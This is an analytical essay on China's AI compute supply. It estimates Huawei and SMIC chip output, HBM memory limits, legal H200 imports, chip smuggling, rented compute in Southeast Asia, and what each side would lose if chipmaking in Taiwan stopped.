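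Every extra pass takes time because it requires another round of coating, exposing, etching and measuring. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, Huawei's AI chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Each pass is also another chance for a misalignment or a stray particle to ruin a die. Multi-patterning also has limits. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for Rubin. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a phone chip made on N+3 found progress on density but a significant gap in efficiency.

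Larger dies have lower yields at the same defect density, because they are more likely to contain a defect and a single one can spoil a whole die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies usable. By the same formula, about 18% of dies would work at the size used in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and about 35% at the smaller size used in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption, but the results are plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that only about 20% of the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, work.

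The smaller dies waste less silicon, but the 950, which uses them, is a weaker chip than the 910C, at about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.8. A SMIC wafer fits about 140 of the smaller dies, so a 35% yield would give about 25 two-die chips, or roughly 12 H100e. A TSMC wafer of Blackwell dies gives about 46 H100e, by the rough calculation used earlier for the Arizona fab. So even if SMIC had as many wafers as TSMC, it would produce only about a quarter of the compute.

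### Counting Huawei's chips by their memory

Epoch AI's model of Huawei's 2026 output starts from memory, which Epoch considers the scarcest input. Each type of chip needs a different kind of memory, so the supply of that kind limits how many chips of that type Huawei can make.

Memory supply limits the 950PR least. The chip uses slower memory, similar to the kind in phones, which the Chinese company CXMT makes in large volumes. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, where slow memory matters less than it does in writing answers. Huawei reportedly aims to make 750,000 of the chips this year.

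The 910C needs HBM, and Huawei's supply comes mostly from a stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million, of the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought before American controls took effect. Production through 2025 used about 7.6 million of these, allowing for a fifth of chips failing in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and HBM smuggled in 2025 is enough for another 150,000.

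The 950DT, which shares its logic dies with the 950PR, needs newer HBM. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, can supply enough of this memory for 240,000 chips, and that smugglers can supply enough for 80,000. The last column of the table divides Epoch AI's total according to each chip's rated speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
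| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Korean stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's output for the year is about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei produces a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's compute is no more than 6% of Nvidia's. Chips with foreign memory account for about 43% of Huawei's compute, and chips with Chinese HBM account for 14%.

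Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative, and the figure for Chinese HBM now looks too high. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that in late October CXMT was still up to two months away from limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a source Huawei did not name. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Huawei's total would fall to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e.

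Rated speed probably also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

### Other estimates

Estimates of Huawei's chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, while Epoch AI estimated 800,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), put the figure at 805,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 as a middle case and 800,000 as an aggressive one. McGuire also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, which doesn't match SemiAnalysis's own figure for that year but is close to its forecast for 2026.

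SemiAnalysis expected output to fall in 2026. It thought CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, and that Huawei would not reach a million chips without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it includes the 950PR, whereas SemiAnalysis had dismissed chips with slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Without the 950PR, which does only some AI work well, Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is 750,000 chips, slightly fewer than in 2025, so that chip accounts for all of Huawei's growth this year.

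Two other figures support a total well above a million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Huawei also expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If revenue per chip stayed at its 2025 level, $12 billion would mean about 1.3 million chips.

The disagreement matters less for the comparison with the United States. Even if Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, as in McGuire's aggressive case, its compute as a share of Nvidia's would fall from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

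### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China makes. If that share holds in 2026, the country's total is about 1.1 million H100e, less than 4% of what the world is adding this year.

Cambricon is the best known of the others. It reportedly aimed to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, with ByteDance as its largest customer. It will probably fall short. Revenue only roughly doubled in the first nine months (郑, 2026, *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*), and China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) attributes a second-quarter slowdown to supply constraints and competition. The company doesn't publish chip counts. When investors asked in October about a rumored million chips, its chairman said it had never given such a figure.

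Cambricon's inventory rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion in September, more than its revenue for those nine months, according to 每日经济新闻's *明年芯片出货超100万颗？寒武纪回应* (2026). The accounts don't show how much of this is dies, memory or finished chips, but some of it is raw material that the company bought early as a strategic reserve. That could keep its production going for a while if supplies stopped.

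MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Hygon, Moore Threads, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips. They add more to the variety of Chinese chips than to the quantity, because many of these companies need the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design is.

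### How much of it was Chinese?

A Huawei chip can contain very little made in China. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei used an intermediary to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Those dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that SemiAnalysis counts in 2024 and 2025. A 910C uses two dies and the older 910B uses one, so the chips needed at most about 2.2 million dies, or perhaps 2.8 million after packaging losses. SMIC also made dies in those years, so TSMC probably didn't supply them all, but McGuire thinks it possible that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs contained SMIC dies. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026.

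China also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the American controls in December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026 too.

Much more of the 950 series is made in China. SMIC makes its logic dies, and most of the memory probably comes from Chinese suppliers. Without foreign memory, Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, can make the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's output. Even those chips may end up in servers with Taiwanese parts. Patel and colleagues believe TSMC also makes Huawei's data center processors and the switches that link its AI chips.

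China's dependence on foreign HBM is not about to end. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which American rules bar both companies from selling to China. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought that chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The earlier date makes it even less likely that Chinese HBM will be ready in time. Rising chip prices also suggest that the dependence will continue. The 950DT's price rose by 20% to 50% in two months this summer as HBM became more expensive, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026).

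### After the stockpile

Epoch AI also projects how much AI compute Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. CXMT had 5,000 wafers a month going into HBM at the end of 2025. In the projection, this rises to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75% of the HBM at first and 65% later, as other chip designers take more, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to about a million in 2028.

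That is eight times as much as in 2026, but Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million H100e by then, so the gap would narrow only from about 200 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and would have only 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's chips would offset part of that change, because they do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026 and would do about 9 times as much in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

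Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Huawei would also need enough advanced logic wafers, about 125,000 a month for 15 million H100e a year if compute per wafer stays at the 950's current level and a fifth of chips fail in packaging. SMIC reportedly hopes to make 100,000 a month within about two years and 500,000 by 2030, but it has no EUV machines and its yields are low, so the second goal looks very ambitious.

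### What losing SMIC capacity would cost

Every chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. If a country has enough logic dies for 3 million chips, enough memory for 1 million and enough packaging for 2 million, it can make 1 million chips. Losing half the memory would halve output, but losing half the logic dies would not change it, because the remaining dies would still be enough for 1.5 million chips.

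SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures suggest that Huawei has access to much more logic-chip capacity than its Ascend AI chips need. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and it expected the Ascends to need at most 20,000. They will probably need far fewer in 2026. The 1.07 million 950-series chips in Epoch AI's model would take about 8,000 wafers a month, even if only 20% of the dies worked and a fifth of the chips then failed in packaging.

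The table applies this pessimistic yield to several sizes of loss. It assumes that memory limits the 950 series to 1.07 million chips and that packaging is not the limit.

| Advanced capacity lost | Wafers left per month | Ascend output lost if Huawei keeps a third of the wafers | Ascend output lost if Huawei gets all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,000 | None | None |
| 75% | 15,000 | 38% | None |
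| 90% | 6,000 | 75% | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, SMIC could lose half its advanced capacity and still make as many Ascend chips. It could lose three-quarters if the government gave Huawei every remaining wafer. Most of the lost production would be phone chips. That would hurt Huawei's phone business, but its Chinese competitors can still buy phone chips from TSMC in peacetime.

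The 60,000-wafer figure is the weakest part of this argument. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. It also puts total capacity at 22 nm and below at 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026, which includes chips far too coarse for AI. If the true figure is 20,000 and Huawei gets a third of it, then at the pessimistic yield, logic chips already limit Ascend output more than any other input. Losing half the capacity would then halve Ascend output, unless Huawei got wafers that now go to other customers.

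The evidence is mixed on whether memory or logic limits Huawei's output. The price rises and the complaints from Chinese chipmakers suggest memory, and SemiAnalysis noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. But half of this year's Ascends are 950PRs, which don't use HBM, and Huawei still can't make enough of them to meet demand, so the limit for those chips could well be SMIC. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter, which leaves very few idle machines to make up for a loss. Memory is probably the limit for the chips with HBM, and logic for at least some of the others. If so, losing half of SMIC's advanced capacity would reduce Huawei's output by less than half.

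Even with plenty of spare capacity, the table would understate the damage to the AI program as a whole. Wafers that go to Huawei in an emergency no longer go to Cambricon and the other designers, who supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. Switching lines is also slow, because not every advanced line runs N+3 and a wafer started the day after an attack would take eight months to become a finished Ascend. Meanwhile, Huawei would have to rely on the dies it had in stock. A war serious enough to damage fabs might also interrupt memory production or packaging, and then there would be no surplus of logic to draw on.

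Packaging is the hardest of the three inputs to judge because no good public estimate of China's capacity exists. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, since companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for the rest of the world for decades. Tom's Hardware says CoWoS-class packaging is still out of China's reach. Both could be right, since China can evidently package hundreds of thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips but has not shown that it can make packages as large as Nvidia's. Packaging may well become the limit on production by 2028, because Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip by then, mostly by putting more silicon into each package.

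Huawei's own fabs should eventually make SMIC less critical. In 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reports that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC within about a year. That doesn't seem to have happened, since in August 2026 James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

### Re-equipping a destroyed fab

The spare capacity helps only if much of the industry survives. Building and equipping an advanced fab takes several years. If China lost most of its advanced fabs, replacing them would take even longer because American, Dutch and Japanese export controls restrict many of the machines that a 7 nm fab needs. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

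China does have some protection, partly because loose controls have let its companies buy far more equipment than they needed at the time. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and SMIC and CXMT have also built up stocks. Japanese and Dutch rules have often followed American ones six months late or not at all. According to SemiAnalysis, some SMIC fabs could still import ASML's NXT:1980 scanner, which is good enough for 7 nm chips. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

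Most of this would help less after an attack than it does now. In a war, foreign governments would probably stop the legal imports, along with spare parts and servicing. CXMT already faces restrictions on critical equipment as it expands (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Tools in storage would help if they survived. So would machines from SMIC's older fabs, because 28 nm production uses some of the same types of DUV scanner as 7 nm. China could probably rebuild some 7 nm capacity this way in two or three years, but it would then make fewer chips for its cars and appliances. Getting back to full capacity could take until Chinese lithography machines are ready, possibly well into the 2030s.

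The relative loss depends heavily on how long the repair takes. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 and is making about 1.1 million more this year. Suppose it kept making 1.1 million a year and got no chips from abroad. If all domestic production stopped for one year, China would end that year with 35% less compute than without the stoppage. If production then resumed at the old rate, the loss would shrink to 21% by the end of the third year. If production stayed at zero, the loss would reach 62% by then. All three percentages would be lower if China kept receiving foreign chips.

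## How much does China depend on imported, smuggled and rented chips?

About two-thirds of the compute that Chinese companies can use comes from foreign chips, based on figures from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies had made, bought, smuggled in or rented, mostly by the end of 2025. The total is 2.8 million H100e, of which about 2 million are in China and the rest are in foreign data centers.

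| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Rented compute | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The first row overstates China's independence, since many of Huawei's chips from those years contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips have much wider ranges, and these chips together make up half the total.

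### Legal imports

For three years Nvidia kept selling to China by designing chips that just met each new American rule. After the October 2022 controls, it sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but about the same computing power as the A100 and H100. Chinese customers bought about 240,000 of them before the United States barred those too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's rated speed but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the United States began requiring a license for them.

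Those 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but this understates how useful they are for answering users' queries. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at that task, which depends most on memory speed. China is therefore better equipped to run its models than its H100e total suggests, though not to train them.

H20 sales to China did not recover. The US government began licensing them in July 2025 and announced in August that it would take 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

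The H200 has followed a similar course. It has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so each one counts as one H100e. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the US government began to review export applications one by one. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them there. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). If all ten had bought that many, China would have received a million H100e, nearly as much as its own industry is making this year.

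In mid-July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia said H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July 26. That revenue was $89.0 billion (NVIDIA 2026), so the sales brought in less than $890 million. Early in the year it had seemed reasonable to expect large deliveries. One forecast was that H200s would supply about 60% of the compute China acquired in 2026 and Huawei about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and from Ascends made illegally abroad.

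Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Reports of near-zero sales were therefore accurate until the summer and are accurate again now, but they were wrong for the quarter in between.

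At about $30,000 each, roughly the H100's launch price, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, and the previous quarter's sales would add fewer than 30,000. Reports from the buyers' side suggest a similar number. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, and several large internet companies had about that many each by November. If all ten approved buyers got 10,000, the total would be 100,000. Probably between 30,000 and 110,000 chips reached the mainland.

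About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to square with Nvidia's reported revenue, which would come to less than $6,000 per chip, far too little, if Nvidia had already sold them. Perhaps most of the chips still belong to Nvidia or a distributor, or perhaps the sources have the number wrong. In either case, few of the chips can be running. Running 600,000 would take roughly a gigawatt, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity for them.

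China's own designers are making about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Legal H200s add at most about 100,000, and smuggling would add 480,000 if it continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025. On those assumptions, legal imports supply about 6% of China's new compute instead of the 60% in the early forecast, and Huawei supplies about half instead of a quarter. The smuggling figure is a guess for 2026, but halving it would raise the legal share only to about 7%.

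The forecast failed mainly because Beijing restricted imports. The United States approved up to a million chips, but China let in only about a tenth of that, even though its companies were short of compute. The Chinese government evidently prefers slower growth now to relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. China has therefore already suffered much of the harm that losing this channel would cause.

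### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled, with a median of 660,000. It uses two methods, one counting the chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and the other counting the chips on sale. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China.

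Epoch AI starts its count of missing chips from allegations in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

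For the Chinese market, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, most handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It assumes that about four-fifths of smuggled chips go through such sellers and gets a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI computes its published estimate as a weighted average of the two methods, drawing random values for every uncertain input many thousands of times.

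Averaging the two methods makes the final range narrower than either method's own range. That is reasonable if their errors are independent, but they probably aren't, because both methods depend heavily on what reporters happened to uncover and some of the same chips appear in both estimates. The real uncertainty is therefore likely to be somewhat wider than the published range, which runs from about 20% to nearly 60% of the compute located in China at the end of 2025 coming from smuggled chips, with a median of about a third.

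Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, because most of them are Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

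The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker than that on Supermicro, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Excluding Megaspeed would reduce the alleged total by about 40%. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

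At the same hearing, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is somewhat more credible because it runs against his company's interest. But it does little to narrow the estimates of smuggling, because none of them was zero and Huang gave no quantity.

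Other estimates are lower but fall within or near Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e is well inside Epoch AI's range, and the Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the center's 2024 figure and Epoch AI borrowed the center's method for the Chinese market. The estimates also change a lot as new cases emerge. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public.

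All of the estimates show that smuggling grew fast. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the growth came from the ban on the H20, and part from smugglers' shift to Blackwell chips. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. The Supermicro prosecution may have reduced the flow, but Chinese companies still have a motive to buy smuggled chips, because few H200s got through and they still can't legally import anything better.

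Smuggled chips are disproportionately important to frontier AI because they include most of the fastest chips in China, which Chinese labs need for training. But Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so their owners may lose more working time to breakdowns than an American company would.

### Rented compute

Chinese companies rent foreign compute on a large scale, mostly in Southeast Asia. The biggest known arrangement is between ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle, around Johor in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. An outside forecast from early this year projected that their largest joint cluster would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips by the summer. That would be roughly 600,000 H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips ever smuggled into China. Tencent and Alibaba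 also have projects in the region.

To reach its estimate of 1.03 million H100e, ChinaTalk started with projects like these and gave each a range of possible sizes. It then added guesses for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported deals. Only a few facilities have a confirmed chip count. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government has not published a figure either. The Commerce Department did not say how much compute was involved when it restricted the practice in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

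Rented compute would be hard to estimate even without secrecy. A Chinese company can rent through a foreign subsidiary, and a cloud company can rent the same chips to a Chinese customer one month and an Indonesian one the next. Announced clusters also take months to fill. Any estimate therefore depends on the date and on who counts as Chinese, and it could be badly out of date within six months.

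ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use this compute for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data center. This is not very convincing, because almost all the traffic in a training run is between chips inside the data center, and the developer only has to send in the training data once and then issue instructions. China's own limits on moving user data abroad look like a more serious obstacle, as a reader of the article pointed out. American politicians believe that training takes place. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on their models.

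American rules mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips until November 19, 2026. On that date the Commerce Department began requiring a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

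The exception seems to cover only the destination, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to serve ByteDance on a large scale. Because export licenses normally matter when chips cross a border or change hands, the rule's surest effect is to stop Chinese companies' rented compute from growing. Its effect on clusters already running will depend on how strictly officials apply it.

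### Two estimates of 2.8 million

The day after publishing its count of chips, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by another analyst. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates how many chips Chinese AI would need for the work it does. The result was also about 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts had not compared numbers beforehand.

The demand-side calculation has four steps.

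- Chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
- Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e installed.
- Training adds about 128,000 H100e, for a total of roughly 558,000.
- Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because the others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for their data center. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

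The last step divides by a utilization rate of 20%, which multiplies the earlier result by five, and that rate comes from conversations and common opinion. At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. An analyst with a rough idea of the right total could easily choose a utilization rate that produces it, without meaning to.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes installed chips that are waiting for work. If 20% is the share of chips in use at a given moment, as the article defines it, then only the compute in use should be divided by it: 237,000 H100e for serving users and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published answer.

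The supply-side total also includes a million H100e that Chinese companies rent, while the demand-side total covers only chips they have bought. Bought and domestic chips make up 1.8 million H100e of the supply-side total, which is comparable to the demand-side total of 2.8 million, or 1.4 million with the correction.

The agreement is therefore mostly luck, but it is still weak evidence that China's compute is in the low millions of H100e rather than a few hundred thousand or ten million. There is a better check for the chips inside China, though not for rented compute. A commenter on the first article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is close to ChinaTalk's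 1.8 million and to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's figures imply.

### What China would lose if each channel closed

If the border closed to new chips, China would still have those it has already bought or smuggled in. It could lose rented compute in a day, without any attack, because the data center's owner controls access.

For a rough comparison, suppose China starts with 2 million H100e at home and 1.03 million rented. Over the next year it would add 1.1 million of its own chips, 100,000 legal imports and 480,000 smuggled H100e, and keep renting the same amount.

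| What stops | Loss on the first day | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | None | 2% |
| Smuggling | None | 10% |
| Rented compute | 34% | 22% |
| All three | 34% | 34% |

Rented compute is by far the largest exposure. ChinaTalk's range implies a first-day loss of 23% to 47%, and even the low estimate exceeds a year's loss from the other two channels combined. The damage to frontier development could be greater than these percentages, because the rented clusters contain newer chips than most of those in China.

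Beijing could replace some of the lost rented compute by letting the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. If there really are 600,000, they would replace more than half of it, although mainland data centers would need time to install them. No American export decision could physically stop this, since the chips are already on Chinese territory.

If an attack damaged data centers in China, rented chips in Malaysia would be a useful reserve as long as the network links still worked, at least if the conflict were not with the United States. Washington has more control over American cloud companies than over Malaysian or Singaporean operators. Those operators might keep serving Chinese customers as long as their chips lasted, but they would risk getting no more from Nvidia.

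Cutting off Chinese renters would also do very little harm to the American program. Cloud companies would lose a large customer, and Oracle would lose its largest. But compute is so scarce that the owners could soon rent most of the chips to someone else. If American labs took all 1.03 million H100e, they would gain the equivalent of about 7% of the 15 million that the United States had at the end of 2025.

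## Who would lose more if Taiwan stopped making chips?

A halt to chipmaking in Taiwan would set back American AI far more than Chinese AI. Almost every new American AI chip passes through Taiwan. About two-thirds of the compute added within China in 2026 came from Chinese chip designers, who increasingly rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. But China's economy as a whole would probably suffer more than America's.

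### How long a halt would last

The mildest way to interrupt Taiwan's exports is a customs quarantine. China would declare the sea and air around Taiwan subject to its own customs law, and its coast guard would inspect cargoes and hold some of them. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report on possible futures for the Taiwan Strait adds that aircraft might have to stop in China for inspection. The chip plants would keep running, and Beijing could hold American orders while letting Chinese ones through, unless Taiwan refused to export on those terms. Beijing could also lift the quarantine in a day. In a similar scenario by the analyst Eyck Freymann, quoted in the newsletter Doomberg, China's measures do not automatically break any supply chain, and the United States has to decide whether to escalate.

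A full blockade would stop chips from leaving Taiwan and fuel and materials from arriving. Bloomberg Economics expects that chip inventories would run out within weeks. It models a year-long blockade, but thinks in reality somebody would break it or Beijing would lift it much sooner. Undamaged fabs could then restart, though exports might take months to resume if the fabs had stood idle. A new chip takes about three months to make even in normal times.

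An invasion could stop production in several ways at once. Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims carefully, because Taiwan is so crowded that military targets are close to industry. Fabs could also lose their utilities, and engineers might not want to work under siege. Staff and power can return within months of a ceasefire, but a wrecked leading-edge fab takes several years to replace. A company replacing several at once would also have to wait for ASML to build the lithography machines.

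China could not avoid this loss by capturing the fabs. A 2026 essay in Domino Theory, a site that covers Taiwan, argues that seizing TSMC would destroy it, because its plants need hundreds of foreign engineers, software updates and constant supplies from Western equipment makers, all of which would stop when the fighting began. This is convincing for the first year or two, but Chinese engineers might eventually get some of the older lines running again.

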